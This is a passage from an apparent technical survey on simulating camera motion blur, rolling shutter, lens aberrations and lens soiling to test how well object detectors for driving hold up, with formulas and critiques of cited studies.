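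The datasets also leave out the delay in auto-exposure. For ImageNet-ES, Baek and colleagues waited seven seconds after each change of light, long enough for a controller to settle. Trying all 27 settings takes 2.4 seconds per scene, which is acceptable for the fixed security cameras that Im and colleagues have in mind. But a camera on a car travelling at 100 km/h moves 67 metres in that time, so the last photograph would show a different scene from the first.

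## Motion blur and rolling shutter

The photographs in ImageNet-ES and SNAP show still scenes, so a long exposure makes them brighter and changes little else. With a camera on a moving car, a long exposure also blurs everything that moves across the frame, and a rolling shutter skews it. Both effects follow from simple geometry, so a tester can estimate their size before simulating them.

### Blur and skew in pixels

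A camera images a point X metres to one side and Z metres away at f × X / Z pixels from the image centre, where f is the focal length in pixels. An object crossing the view at speed v travels v × t metres during an exposure of t seconds, so its image moves by

blur = f × v × t / Z

With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a camera sees a car crossing at 15 m/s, 30 m away, move across the image at 2,000 × 15 / 30 = 1,000 pixels per second. A 10 ms exposure therefore blurs each point on the car over 10 pixels.

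In a rolling shutter, every row has the same exposure time but starts slightly later than the row above, as *Towards High-Frequency Tracking and Fast Edge-Aware Optimization* (2023) describes. The skew between the top and bottom of an object depends on how long the sensor takes to read the rows that the object covers:

skew = f × v × t_rows / Z

A car 1.5 m tall covers 100 rows at this distance. If the sensor takes 30 microseconds to read each row, reading those rows takes 3 ms, and the bottom of the car appears 3 pixels further along than the top.

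Shortening the exposure reduces blur and increases noise, but leaves the skew unchanged. The car's blur is 1 pixel with a 1 ms exposure in bright sun and 30 pixels with a 30 ms exposure at night, while its skew is 3 pixels in both cases. Doubling the distance to the car halves the blur but cuts the skew to a quarter, because the car also covers half as many rows.

Blur from camera rotation does not shrink with distance. When a car turns 90 degrees in three seconds, the scene moves across the image at about 1,050 pixels per second (f times the rotation rate in radians per second). A 10 ms exposure then smears a stationary pedestrian 30 m away, who appears about 33 pixels wide, by almost a third of that width.

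### How much blur a detector tolerates

Lin, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Camera Exposure Time for Automotive Applications*, tested the YOLOv5m detector on simulated images of a stop sign at different sizes. Their simulator blurs each image along a straight line and adds shot noise and dark noise. At a 30 ms exposure, the detector's confidence stayed high for a sign 32 pixels wide until the sign moved at about 200 pixels per second, which is 6 pixels of blur. For a sign 50 pixels wide, the limit was about 600 pixels per second, or 18 pixels of blur. At higher speeds, confidence fell sharply and the detector eventually missed the sign.

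Detection failed at a blur of about a fifth of the sign's width for the smaller sign and about a third for the larger one. These limits are rough because they come from one detector and one kind of object. To check the simulator, the paper compares one simulated picture of a test chart with a real one and notes similar artefacts in both, but doesn't measure the difference.

Lin, Mullins and colleagues also provide a tool that calculates blur from speed and distance. For a car crossing at 50 km/h, 100 m away, with a 30 ms exposure, it gives 9.8 pixels of blur. The tool assumes 41 pixels per degree across the whole image, but a lens that keeps straight lines straight has fewer at the centre. For the same image width and field of view, the formula above gives only 7.3 pixels there. The 2.5-pixel difference matters for a small sign that fails at 6 pixels of blur.

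### Three ways to simulate motion blur

The simplest simulator blurs the whole image in one direction, as ImageNet-C's motion blur filter does. It needs only one image, but it blurs a distant road sign as much as a passing car.

A blur kernel whose line starts at each pixel and runs in one direction also moves objects away from their labels. *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection* (Sayed and Brostow, 2020) identifies this fault in ImageNet-C and its detection version, COCO-C. A 10-pixel line shifts an object's centre by about 5 pixels. For an object 32 pixels wide, the original box and the shifted one have an IoU of only 0.73. A detector that located the blurred object perfectly would be marked wrong at five of the ten IoU thresholds in mAP@0.5:0.95.

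Sayed and Brostow correct the fault by centring each blur pattern. They also replace straight lines with random camera paths, ranging from shaky to nearly straight, and train with boxes enlarged to cover the whole smear. Of the remedies they tried, changing the labels helped detection most. Deblurring first helped only partly and made processing about 12 times slower. The outcome of a blur test therefore depends on which box its designer considers correct. For a 32-pixel object with 10 pixels of blur, the original and enlarged boxes have an IoU of 0.76.

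The second method averages successive frames of high-speed video. Each object's blur then follows its own movement, even if the object turns or changes speed, but the frames must be close together in time. At 500 frames a second, a 10 ms exposure contains five frames, so the crossing car appears as five overlapping copies, 2 pixels apart.

Hefny, Dantu and Ko (2026), in *SLAM Adversarial Lab*, use a third method, which calculates blur from depth, driving speed and exposure time. The camera moves forward by

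ΔZ = (speed in km/h / 3.6) × (exposure in ms / 1,000)

The simulator uses each pixel's depth to calculate where the point it shows would appear after the camera moves forward ΔZ metres, then blurs along the line between the two positions. A point at a depth of Z metres that appears r pixels from the image centre moves r × ΔZ / (Z − ΔZ) pixels, so blur increases towards the edges of the image and for nearby objects.

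The method assumes that the camera moves straight ahead, that nothing else in the scene moves, and that the shutter is global (all rows record at once). The table shows the effect of assuming that nothing else moves. It gives the blur in pixels for a car driving at 50 km/h, with a 10 ms exposure and a focal length of 2,000 pixels. The values are calculated from the formulas above, with the line kernel set to 10 pixels.

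| Object | Real blur | Line kernel | Depth-aware blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car crossing at 15 m/s, 30 m away, near the centre (r = 100) | About 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Parked car, 10 m away, near the edge (r = 800) | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| Road sign, 100 m away, near the centre (r = 100) | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 |

Depth-aware blur is accurate for stationary objects but leaves the crossing car, the object most likely to cause a collision, almost sharp. The line kernel blurs the car correctly only because the tester chose its length to match, and it also smears a sign that a real camera would record sharply.

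Physical units make implausible settings easy to spot. The strongest setting in *SLAM Adversarial Lab* combines a speed of 120 km/h with a 100 ms exposure, during which the camera moves 3.3 m. A camera with that exposure could record at most ten frames a second.

Hefny and colleagues tested blur only in combination with rain, and only on SLAM systems. At the strongest setting, the position error of ORB-SLAM3, which tracks image features, was 0.17 m with rain alone and 0.36 m with rain and blur. For GigaSLAM, a learned system, the error rose from 0.79 m to 8.19 m. Blur added to the error caused by rain, but its effect without rain is unknown.

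### Simulated blur against real blur

Because real blurred photographs rarely come with object labels, researchers have mostly compared simulated and real blur by training deblurring networks. For *Realistic Blur Synthesis for Learning Image Deblurring*, Rim, Kim and colleagues (2022) built a rig that splits the light from one lens between two cameras. One takes a single 100 ms exposure while the other takes nine sharp frames of 5 ms each. Their dataset, RSBlur, contains 13,358 real blurred images of 697 outdoor scenes, each with its sharp frames. The nine frames cover only 45 of the 100 ms, so averaging them leaves gaps that the real blur doesn't have.

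Rim and colleagues trained the same network on differently simulated blur and tested each version on real blurred photographs.

| Training images | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|
| Nine frames averaged as finished images | 30.12 |
| Nine frames averaged with the tone curve undone | 30.90 |
| The same, with Gaussian noise | 31.69 |
| 65 frames (gaps filled by interpolation), no noise | 30.20 |
| 65 frames with Gaussian noise | 31.77 |
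| Clipped highlights added | 31.83 |
| Shot and read noise in RAW, then ISP processing | 32.06 |
| Real blurred photographs | 32.53 |

Interpolating extra frames to smooth the blur made the result worse at first, because averaging more frames removes more noise and leaves the picture cleaner than a real one. With noise added back, interpolation gained only 0.08 dB. Noise mattered far more than the smoothness of the blur. The full simulation closed about 80 per cent of the gap between the crudest version and real photographs.

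The frames can also introduce error. High-speed cameras need very short exposures, and *Towards Real-World Video Deblurring by Exploring Blur Formation Process* (2022) lists noise as one reason synthetic blur differs from real blur. *Blur Interpolation Transformer for Real-World Motion from Blur* (2022) reports visible artefacts when a model trained on synthetic blur processes real blurred video.

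Two real datasets show how far the right simulation depends on the camera. RealBlur contains photographs from a Sony camera, mostly in low light, and BSD contains videos from a machine-vision camera. Rim and colleagues scored networks on both:

| Training images | Tested on RealBlur (dB) | Tested on BSD (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Real images from RealBlur | 30.79 | 29.67 |
| Real images from BSD | 28.66 | 33.35 |
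| Averaged video, Gaussian noise, clipped highlights | 29.95 | 31.41 |
| Averaged video, with the Sony's noise and ISP | 30.32 | 30.48 |
| Random blur kernels, with the Sony's noise and ISP | 30.75 | 29.72 |

Real images from a camera other than the one used for the test photographs did worse than simulated images on both test sets. Modelling the Sony's noise and processing raised the score for averaged video on the Sony's photographs but lowered it by 0.9 dB on the other camera's photographs, so a more detailed camera model helps only if it matches the camera that took the test photographs.

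On RealBlur, training with the random kernels, each applied to a whole image, scored within 0.04 dB of training with real data. On BSD, it scored worse than training with averaged video. This may be because a single kernel imitates camera shake well but cannot give each moving object its own blur.

Rendering offers another source of training pairs. Lee, Park and Lee (2024), in *GS-Blur*, reconstruct 3D scenes from photographs and move a virtual camera through them along random paths. They report that models trained on these pairs deblur real images better than models trained on earlier datasets. The blur comes only from the camera's movement, so a test built this way would lack blur from moving objects such as crossing cars.

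None of these comparisons involves a detector, so the ranking of the simulators could change if the score were the number of missed cars.

### Rolling shutter in a game engine

To simulate a rolling shutter, a tester needs the scene at a different moment for each image row. For *Let's Roll*, Hu, Datta and colleagues (2023) rendered city streets with pedestrians in Unreal Engine 5 at 32,400 frames a second, with 1,080 rows per frame. Row 1 of the rolling-shutter image comes from the first frame, row 2 from the second, and so on through row 1,080, which gives a readout time of 1/30 of a second. The first frame serves as the matching global-shutter image.

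The pedestrians walk at up to 2 m/s in the normal dataset and ten times faster in the other. For each speed and shutter type, Hu and colleagues made 1,000 images, including 100 for testing. They trained two detectors pretrained on COCO, YOLOv8 (a fast one-stage detector) and DETR (a transformer-based detector). They tested each detector on the same kind of image it was trained on.

| Detector | Walking speed | Global, IoU 0.5 | Rolling, IoU 0.5 | Global, IoU 0.5–0.95 | Rolling, IoU 0.5–0.95 |
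|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | Normal | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| DETR | Normal | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| YOLOv8 | Ten times faster | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| DETR | Ten times faster | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

At the loose threshold, the shutter type changed the scores by no more than 0.02. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop at the stricter thresholds to the pedestrians' distorted shapes. They conclude that coarse detection may not need rolling-shutter correction, but that applications requiring precise positions may need it.

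The geometry does not support that explanation. The average box in the normal rolling-shutter training set covers 7,725 pixels. If it is three times as tall as it is wide, it measures about 51 by 152 pixels, and the sensor reads it in 4.7 ms. A pedestrian of that size walking at 2 m/s is skewed by less than 1 pixel. The same calculation gives a skew of about 12 pixels for the fast dataset. Yet the strict scores fell more at normal speed (0.16 for YOLOv8 and 0.12 for DETR) than at high speed (0.13 and 0.05).

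Labelling is a more likely cause. The engine drew the boxes for the global-shutter images, while people drew those for the rolling-shutter images by hand. The hand-drawn boxes were 29 per cent smaller on average in the normal training set and 4 per cent smaller in the fast set, and the score also dropped more in the normal set. Hand-drawn boxes also vary by a few pixels, which lowers a strict score but hardly affects a loose one.

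A test of YOLOv8 trained only on COCO supports the same conclusion. At the loose threshold, it scored 0.12 on pedestrians in the normal global-shutter images and 0.67 in the rolling-shutter ones. A skew of less than a pixel cannot explain that gap, so the two sets must differ in something besides the shutter.

The agreement at the loose threshold is also less informative than it looks. Twelve pixels of skew would widen the box around a fast pedestrian from 62 to 74 pixels, and the two boxes would still have an IoU of 0.84. Skew would have to double an object's width to bring the IoU down to 0.5. The score at the loose threshold would therefore stay the same unless skew stopped the detector from recognising a person.

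Recognition did get worse in another test. On the combined set of slow and fast pedestrians, YOLOv8 scored 0.82 on rolling-shutter images when trained on rolling-shutter images, but 0.63 when trained on global-shutter images, both at the loose threshold. The difference in labels may explain part of this gap, but the claim that correction is unnecessary is based on detectors trained on rolling-shutter images.

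Position and distance estimates are more sensitive to rolling shutter than box scores are. At 30 microseconds per row, a 1,080-row sensor takes about 32 ms to read a frame, and a car crossing at 15 m/s travels almost half a metre in that time. Even if the box fits the car's image perfectly, the software can place the car where it was when the frame began. If skew widens the 33-pixel pedestrian's box by 3 pixels, a system that judges distance by box width puts the pedestrian at about 27.5 m instead of 30 m.

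*Let's Roll* contains no real camera images, and each frame covers so little time that its rows have almost no motion blur. A real camera at dusk would record both motion blur and rolling-shutter skew, with far more blur than skew.

### Real pairs and the failure of synthetic training

*Learning Adaptive Warping for Real-World Rolling Shutter Correction* (Cao, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents BS-RSC, a dataset of 80 pairs of real videos with 50 frames each, mainly street scenes with cars and people. A beam splitter gave a rolling-shutter camera and a global-shutter camera the same view. Both cameras used a 1 ms exposure to avoid blur, and the global shutter fired when the rolling-shutter camera reached its middle row.

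Cao and colleagues found that networks trained on simulated images to remove the skew transferred poorly. A network trained on Fastec-RS, a synthetic set, failed to remove the skew from the images of a third rolling-shutter camera and added blur and artefacts. The same network trained on BS-RSC produced better-looking images. Cao and colleagues judged the results by eye because the third camera was not paired with a global-shutter camera.

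They give two reasons for the poor transfer. Fastec-RS comes mostly from a camera moving horizontally, so a network trained on it gets few examples of the shaking, turning and independent object movement in real video. Its images are also full of line artefacts, which can arise when the source video has fewer frames than the image has rows. The 2,400-frame-a-second camera used for Fastec-RS records 80 frames in 1/30 of a second, so each frame would have to supply 13 or 14 rows of a 1,080-row image, and slanted edges would look stepped. Hu and colleagues avoided this by rendering one frame per row.

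Simulators built from recorded drives can also model rolling shutter. *Unified Sensor Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) assigns each pixel its own recording time and moves the virtual camera accordingly, and it treats lidar the same way. The paper describes this as essential for accurate reconstruction at driving speeds, a claim about the images rather than detector performance.

BS-RSC could supply the real-camera test that *Let's Roll* lacks. A tester could run one detector on the rolling-shutter and global-shutter images of each pair and count the cars and pedestrians it finds in only one of them. Running it on two successive global-shutter frames would show how many detections change by chance. Neither count requires new labels. Both could be repeated with simulated skew added to the global-shutter images to see whether the detector loses the same objects.

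## Lens blur and chromatic aberration

Unlike motion blur, lens blur occurs even when nothing moves. It comes from aberrations, which are failures of the lens to bring all the light from one point together on the sensor. Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023) point out in *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* that makers of mass-produced car cameras may compromise on optical quality to save money, and that heat can worsen aberrations while a camera is in use.

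### What each aberration does to a point

| Aberration | What the light does | Image of a single point |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus | All rays meet in front of the sensor or behind it | An even disc |
| Spherical aberration | Rays through the rim of the lens meet at a different distance from rays through the middle | A bright core with a faint halo |
| Coma | Rays from a point off to one side land in different places, depending on how far from the middle of the lens they pass | A comet with a widening tail |
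| Astigmatism | Rays in one plane meet at a different distance from rays in the plane at right angles to it | A short line, an ellipse or a cross |
| Chromatic aberration | Each colour bends by a different amount | Coloured discs of different sizes, or red and blue points side by side |

The shape of the blur affects which features a network can still detect. Astigmatism can blur a horizontal kerb and leave a lamp post sharp, whereas defocus softens both equally. Geometric distortion, which bends straight lines, moves points without blurring them.

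### One PSF for each colour

To simulate a lens, a program replaces every pixel with a copy of the PSF, scaled by the pixel's brightness, and adds up the overlapping copies. This operation, a convolution, runs separately for each colour channel c:

out_c(x, y) = Σ PSF_c(u, v) × in_c(x − u, y − v)

The sum covers all positions (u, v) in the PSF. The values of each PSF add up to 1, so the blur spreads the light without changing its total.

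Giving the channels different PSFs produces coloured fringes. Suppose a lens focuses green sharply but spreads red and blue evenly over three pixels. The table shows the resulting red, green and blue values at an edge between black and white. It also shows a simpler method, which leaves every channel sharp but moves red one pixel towards the dark side and blue one pixel towards the bright side.

| Position | Separate PSFs | Red-blue shift |
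|---|---|---|
| Second-last black pixel | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Last black pixel | 0.33, 0, 0.33 (purple) | 1, 0, 0 (red) |
| First white pixel | 0.67, 1, 0.67 (pale green) | 1, 1, 0 (yellow) |
| Second white pixel | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Blurring each colour channel with its own PSF gives a white object a purple fringe all the way round, as real lenses do when colours focus at different distances. Shifting the channels relative to each other gives it red and yellow on one side and blue and cyan on the other, as real lenses do when the colours form images of slightly different sizes.

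Shifting one colour channel by a constant amount only roughly imitates the difference in size between the red and blue images. If the red image is 0.1 per cent larger than the blue one, the red and blue copies of an edge lie 1 pixel apart at 1,000 pixels from the image centre, but only 0.1 pixels apart at 100. A constant shift produces the same fringe everywhere, even at the centre, where the lens produces none. Slightly enlarging the red channel instead corrects this, but leaves each channel sharper than a real lens would.

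### Blur that changes across the image

Most lenses are sharpest near the centre of the image, so a simulator needs different point spread functions (PSFs) for different image positions. An object's distance matters less for a car's fixed-focus camera, because everything more than several metres away is about equally blurred.

Engineers measure sharpness by how much contrast fine stripes keep. MTF50 is the stripe frequency, in cycles per pixel, at which half the contrast remains, so an MTF50 of 0.25 corresponds to stripes that repeat every 4 pixels. Software can calculate MTF50 from a single slightly tilted edge, so it can measure sharpness in ordinary scenes.

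Jakab, Barthel and colleagues (2025), in *SOLAS*, used this method to blur two simulated fisheye pictures from a car's left mirror camera. They traced light through a doublet (a lens made of two pieces of glass) and calculated grids of PSFs for red, green and blue. Each PSF then blurred its own part of the picture. A grid of 32 by 24 PSFs gave a smoother result than one of 8 by 6. MTF50 was between 0.2 and 0.25 before blurring. Afterwards it was unchanged at the centre, 0.057 lower between the centre and the edge, and 0.086 lower at the edge, where coma and astigmatism were strongest. The pictures had no visible colour fringes.

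The doublet covers only 2 degrees on either side of its axis, far less than a fisheye lens. Jakab and colleagues say the result is unrealistic because the pictures were taken with a different lens. They checked their calculated point spread functions against commercial optics software, not a physical lens, and did not run a detector.

Müller, Brummel and Braun (2021), in *Spatial recall index for machine learning algorithms*, tested a detector on pictures blurred by a simulated three-element lens. They calculated a point spread function for every pixel and colour and applied the blur to 5,258 daytime pictures from BDD100K. They then ran a COCO-trained Mask R-CNN on the blurred pictures without retraining it. With the lens at its normal focus, average precision (AP) for cars fell by 2.8 points. Defocusing the simulated lens by 1.25 wavelengths, to imitate the effect heat can have, lowered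 AP by 10.5 or 11.1 points, depending on the direction of defocus.

Medium-sized cars, with bounding boxes between 32 × 32 and 96 × 96 pixels, lost only 5.4 or 7.0 points. Large cars are easy to detect, so the small ones probably lost the most. The direction of defocus matters because this lens forms its sharpest image on a curved surface. Defocus in one direction mainly blurs the centre of the image, while defocus in the other mainly blurs the edges.

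The losses also varied by position. For each pixel, Müller and colleagues calculated what share of the labelled cars covering it the detector found. When the edges were blurrier than the rest of the image, this share fell by an average of 8.2 points, with most of the loss near the edges. AP alone would not show that the detector had become worse at finding cars entering from the side.

Small simplifications in the lens model may have less effect on the overall score. The survey *Surround-View Fisheye Optics in Computer Vision and Simulation* (2024) lists a 2022 test of the same type of lens on 10,000 BDD100K images. AP fell from 61 per cent to between 54 and 55 per cent, and it varied little between several approximate versions of the model.

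### How OpticsBench builds its blur

OpticsBench, the benchmark that Müller, Braun and Keuper introduced in 2023, tests one aberration at a time. Its PSFs come from a description of the light wave as it leaves the lens. A perfect lens sends out a wave that converges evenly on one point, while in a real lens parts of the wave run slightly ahead or behind. Zernike polynomials are standard patterns for these errors across a round opening, and each pattern corresponds to a kind of aberration. The total error is

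W = λ × (A₁Z₁ + A₂Z₂ + …)

where λ is the wavelength of the light, each Z is a pattern and each A its strength. The defocus pattern is 2ρ² − 1, where ρ is 0 at the middle of the opening and 1 at the rim. At a strength of 0.5, light through the rim is a full wavelength out of step with light through the middle. A Fourier transform of the distorted wave, squared in magnitude, gives the PSF.

Müller and colleagues start from a lens with only small errors. Its defocus is 0.33 wavelengths for red, 0.11 for green and −0.42 for blue, so red and blue focus on opposite sides of the sensor. They then add an aberration from one of four groups: astigmatism, coma, trefoil (which spreads a point into three arms), and defocus or spherical aberration. Each group has two kernels, such as horizontal and vertical coma, at each of five severity levels, for 40 kernels in total.

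To compare shapes fairly, they matched each kernel's size to that of the ImageNet-C disc at the same severity level, adjusting the aberration strength in steps of 0.1 wavelengths to find the best overall fit. They judged the fit by MTF50 and the area under the contrast curve in four directions, and by PSNR and SSIM for both the kernels and test charts blurred with them.

Applying four groups of lens aberrations at five severity levels to 50,000 ImageNet pictures produces one million images. The tests covered 65 standard networks and five versions of ResNet-50 trained for robustness. Under level 5 astigmatism, the standard ResNet-50 lost almost 65 points of accuracy, while a version trained with DeepAugment lost 52.

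The table shows how the matched shapes affected the accuracy (in per cent) of another network, DenseNet161, on a 100-category subset of ImageNet. The network scored 79.2 on clean pictures.

| Blur | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc from ImageNet-C | 55.5 | 32.0 | 14.5 |
| Astigmatism | 50.3 | 26.8 | 12.3 |
| Defocus or spherical aberration | 49.9 | 27.0 | 13.2 |
| Coma | 54.3 | 29.5 | 20.6 |
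| Trefoil | 57.3 | 30.1 | 20.9 |

The disc was easier than astigmatism at all three levels but harder than coma at level 5. The gaps are at most 6.4 points, and imperfect matching may explain part of them. *Impact of Visual Range Optical Blur Aberrations on Deep Learning based Models* (Müller, 2025) reports that accuracy under other blurs differed from accuracy under the disc by up to 5 per cent overall, but by up to 30 per cent within single categories.

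### A weak proxy for ranking networks

Gaps of a few points can reorder networks of similar quality. Müller, Braun and Keuper measured this reordering with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put every pair of networks in the same order and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. The average correlation between the disc and the four aberration groups was 0.28, so the tests agreed on only about 64 per cent of pairs (calculated from the correlation). They therefore call the disc a weak proxy for robustness to real aberrations.

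In a follow-up, *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection*, Müller, Braun and Keuper (2025) compared the 50 best networks at level 4 and found an average correlation of 0.21 with the disc as the reference. Leaving out the networks trained for robustness raised it to between 0.29 and 0.36 for three of the groups, but for coma it was 0.06, no better than chance. Restricting the comparison to the best networks lowers the correlation because they are harder to tell apart. Correlations were similarly weak with one of the aberrations as the reference, so no single blur shape is a good substitute for the others.

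Müller, Braun and Keuper also built kernels with severe red and green fringes and tested five networks on them. The fringes made little difference, with accuracy at most 0.3 points lower and up to 2.3 points higher than with the ordinary kernels. The fisheye survey likewise rates the effect of chromatic aberration as neutral in a 2018 detection study on KITTI. Ceccarelli and Secci, by contrast, found chromatic aberration the most damaging of the camera failures they tested, but their hand-set fringes or strict overlap threshold could explain the larger losses.

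Müller and colleagues caution that their kernels blur images more than a real lens normally would, so the accuracy losses are an upper bound for whole images. They add that blur may still be this severe relative to the size of a pedestrian tens of pixels tall.

### Detectors and 100 real lens designs

The 2025 follow-up replaces single aberrations with the mixtures found in real lenses. Müller and colleagues ray-traced 718 published photographic lens designs and ranked them by average MTF50. They picked 100 designs spread evenly from worst to best and blurred 1,000 COCO pictures with each. They treated each picture as a small piece of a larger frame, at one of five distances from the lens centre. The table gives mAP in per cent for five of the eight detectors and the average of all eight.

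| Detector | Clean | 100 lens designs | OpticsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 58.9 | 50.4 | 38.0 |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | 51.9 | 43.2 | 29.4 |
| YOLO-X | 50.6 | 43.8 | 30.6 |
| Deformable DETR | 46.6 | 36.8 | 21.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | 37.4 | 29.1 | 16.8 |
| Average of all eight | 47.0 | 38.6 | 25.7 |

The real designs lowered the detectors' mAP by 8.4 points on average, compared with 21.3 for OpticsBench. Average mAP was 40.9 at the lens centre and 35.7 at the edge. Neither loss is an estimate for a typical car camera. The designs are for photographic lenses, and the even spread gives rare, poor lenses the same weight as common ones. The loss also depends on pixel size, which Müller and colleagues set for each lens so that the finest pattern the sensor could record kept about 20 per cent of its contrast. Larger pixels would have hidden some of the blur.

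The eight detectors kept nearly the same ranking throughout. YOLO-X overtook Cascade Mask R-CNN on the lens designs, and RetinaNet also overtook Deformable DETR on OpticsBench. The detectors' ranking is easier to preserve than that of the best classifiers because the detectors differ much more in quality.

A lens's MTF50 predicted the average mAP well, with a linear correlation of 0.84 or 0.89 (the paper gives both figures). An engineer can therefore use MTF50 to estimate how much a lens will lower detectors' mAP in general, but not to tell which of two similar networks performs better with that lens's blur.

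Much of the damage on OpticsBench was to recognition. In an error analysis of the full COCO validation set, wrong classes accounted for 5.3 points of lost score, up from 2.7 on clean pictures, while the loss from badly placed boxes fell from 6.4 to 5.6 points. Its simulation leaves out sensor noise and the ISP, and COCO's pictures already contain blur from the cameras that took them. Its kernels come from lens designs, whereas some full camera simulators use PSFs measured on a physical lens.

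### The detectors that learned to live with blur

Jakab, Braun and colleagues (2024), in *SS-SFR*, got a very different result. They blurred 2,126 pictures from Virtual KITTI, a computer-generated recreation of several KITTI drives, using Gaussian filters with a standard deviation (σ) of 1, 2 or 3 pixels. They trained and tested three detectors separately on each version of the pictures. The detector scores are mAP in per cent, and the third column is calculated from the filter's formula.

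| σ in pixels | Measured MTF50 | MTF50 of the filter alone | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blur | 0.245 | – | 69.45 | 60.06 | 61.91 |
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.187 | 69.05 | 59.82 | 62.28 |
| 2 | 0.120 | 0.094 | 69.06 | 59.70 | 61.15 |
| 3 | 0.119 | 0.062 | 69.17 | 59.20 | 61.10 |

MTF50 fell by about half, from 0.245 to 0.119 cycles per pixel, but the best and worst scores differed by only 0.58 per cent for Faster R-CNN, 1.45 per cent for YOLOF and 1.93 per cent for DETR. These relative differences equal between 0.4 and 1.2 points of mAP.

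The pictures were probably blurrier than the measured MTF50 suggests. A Gaussian filter has an MTF50 of about 0.187 / σ, and any softness already in a picture can only lower the picture's MTF50. At σ = 3, the true value should be 0.062 or less, about half the measured value. The measurement may be too high because the edge-detection software skipped the blurriest edges.

Weak blur cannot explain the small losses. A Gaussian with σ = 3 spreads light about as widely as a disc with a radius of 6 pixels, the size used for level 3 defocus blur in ImageNet-C. On COCO, OpticsBench kernels averaging about this size reduced detectors' mAP by almost half.

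The task may have helped, because Virtual KITTI labels only vehicles and so gives a detector few classes to confuse, whereas COCO has 80 classes and blur mainly increased classification errors there. Jakab and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The scores by object size are mostly inconclusive. Scores for medium-sized objects fell by 1.2 to 2.4 points between no blur and σ = 3. For small objects, where blur should lower scores most, Faster R-CNN's score rose from 51.3 to 56.1 and YOLOF's from 26.2 to 30.6. These gains are probably noise, because the test set has only about 213 images.

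The most likely explanation is that each detector was trained on pictures with the same blur as its test pictures, and Jakab and colleagues suggest that the models learned to handle it. They did not check this directly by training a detector on sharp pictures and testing it on blurred ones. The OpticsBench experiments offer some support. Adding random aberration kernels to the training of a ResNeXt50 classifier raised its accuracy at level 3 from 24.9 to 54.4 per cent, while its accuracy on clean pictures fell from 77.4 to 75.6 per cent. Similar training for a Faster R-CNN detector on COCO raised its mAP on blurred pictures by 7.7 per cent on average.

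In both cases, training removed less of the loss than it seems to have done on Virtual KITTI. That dataset consists of a few continuous drives. If the split put some neighbouring frames in the training set and others in the test set, the detectors had already seen almost the same scenes with the same blur.

Jakab and colleagues conclude that an out-of-focus camera may not significantly affect object detection, but their results support this only for a detector trained on images with the same blur. The 2021 test on BDD100K, in which the car detector lost up to 11 points of AP, better represents a lens that drifts out of focus after training.

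## Dirt and water on the lens: the WoodScape data

Dirt on the outside of a lens also shows up as blur, but the dirt itself is out of focus and the scene behind it can stay sharp. A car's forward camera usually sits behind the windscreen, but the surround-view cameras, used for parking and slow manoeuvres, are exposed at the front, at the rear and on the wing mirrors, where tyres throw mud and water at them.

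### How dirt forms an image

Each pixel collects a beam of light as wide as the lens opening, so it records the average effect of all the dirt the beam crosses. A speck smaller than the opening dims a soft patch without fully blocking any pixel. A speck 1 mm wide, 15 mm in front of a 3 mm opening on a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, removes at most 11 per cent of the light, over a patch about 530 pixels wide. A fisheye lens has a much smaller opening. If the opening is 0.6 mm wide, the glass is 10 mm in front of it and the focal length is 390 pixels, the same speck blocks all the light in a spot about 16 pixels wide, and its whole shadow, including the faded edge, is about 60 pixels wide. These sizes are assumed, but they show why mud can appear solid in one camera's image and as a faint smudge in another's.

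Dirt also adds light. Gu, Ramamoorthi and colleagues (2009), in *Removing Image Artifacts Due to Dirty Camera Lenses and Thin Occluders*, describe both effects in one equation:

I = I₀ × (α ∗ k) + I_α ∗ k

I₀ is the image that a clean lens would record. α is the share of light that the dirt lets through at each point, from 0 for solid mud to 1 for clean glass. I_α is the light that the dirt scatters into the camera from the sky, the sun or headlamps. ∗ is convolution, and k is the camera's PSF for something touching the lens, which blurs both the dimming and the scattered light.

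For thin dirt, the scattered light depends on the thickness of the dirt and on the total light reaching the lens, but not on the object behind the dirt. The equation then becomes

I = I₀ × a + c × b

The maps a and b are fixed for a given camera and the dirt on its lens, while c, the total light, changes with the scene. To test this, Gu and colleagues projected shifted checkerboards onto a scene and photographed it through a dirty lens. The black squares give off no light, so any light the camera records there has been scattered. From these pictures they predicted the photograph of the fully lit scene with a mean error of 0.6 per cent.

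The scattered light causes most of the contrast loss. The table shows invented light levels, as a share of the sensor's maximum, for a pale wall and a pedestrian in dark clothing seen through dirt that blocks half the light.

| Condition | Wall | Pedestrian | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean lens | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4.0 |
| Dirt that scatters no light | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4.0 |
| Dirt under an overcast sky (adds 0.05) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 2.5 |
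| The same dirt in low sun (adds 0.50) | 0.70 | 0.55 | 1.3 |

A simulator that only darkens the picture leaves the ratio at 4, so it doesn't reproduce the case in which the pedestrian almost disappears. The equation assumes thin dirt and fairly even light, and it has no term for water drops, which bend light and distort whatever is behind them.

### The cameras and the labels

*WoodScape* is the main public source of real soiled images from cars. Yogamani, Hughes and colleagues (2019) recorded it in the United States, Europe and China with four one-megapixel fisheye cameras, each with a 190-degree field of view, that together cover everything around the car. One of the dataset's nine tasks is soiling detection, in which a network has to find the dirt on the lens. A car can use the result to start a lens washer, trust its other networks less in the dirty area, or choose a method for restoring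 the image.

*SoilingNet* (Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues, 2019) describes the larger collection behind the public images. It holds 76,448 pictures, sampled as every tenth frame of short videos, and almost half are clean. Annotators drew a rough polygon around each soiled region and marked it as opaque if nobody could tell what lay behind it, or transparent if the scene was blurred or distorted but its colours still showed through. Mud and dust are usually opaque, and water and ice are usually transparent, though water often produces opaque regions too.

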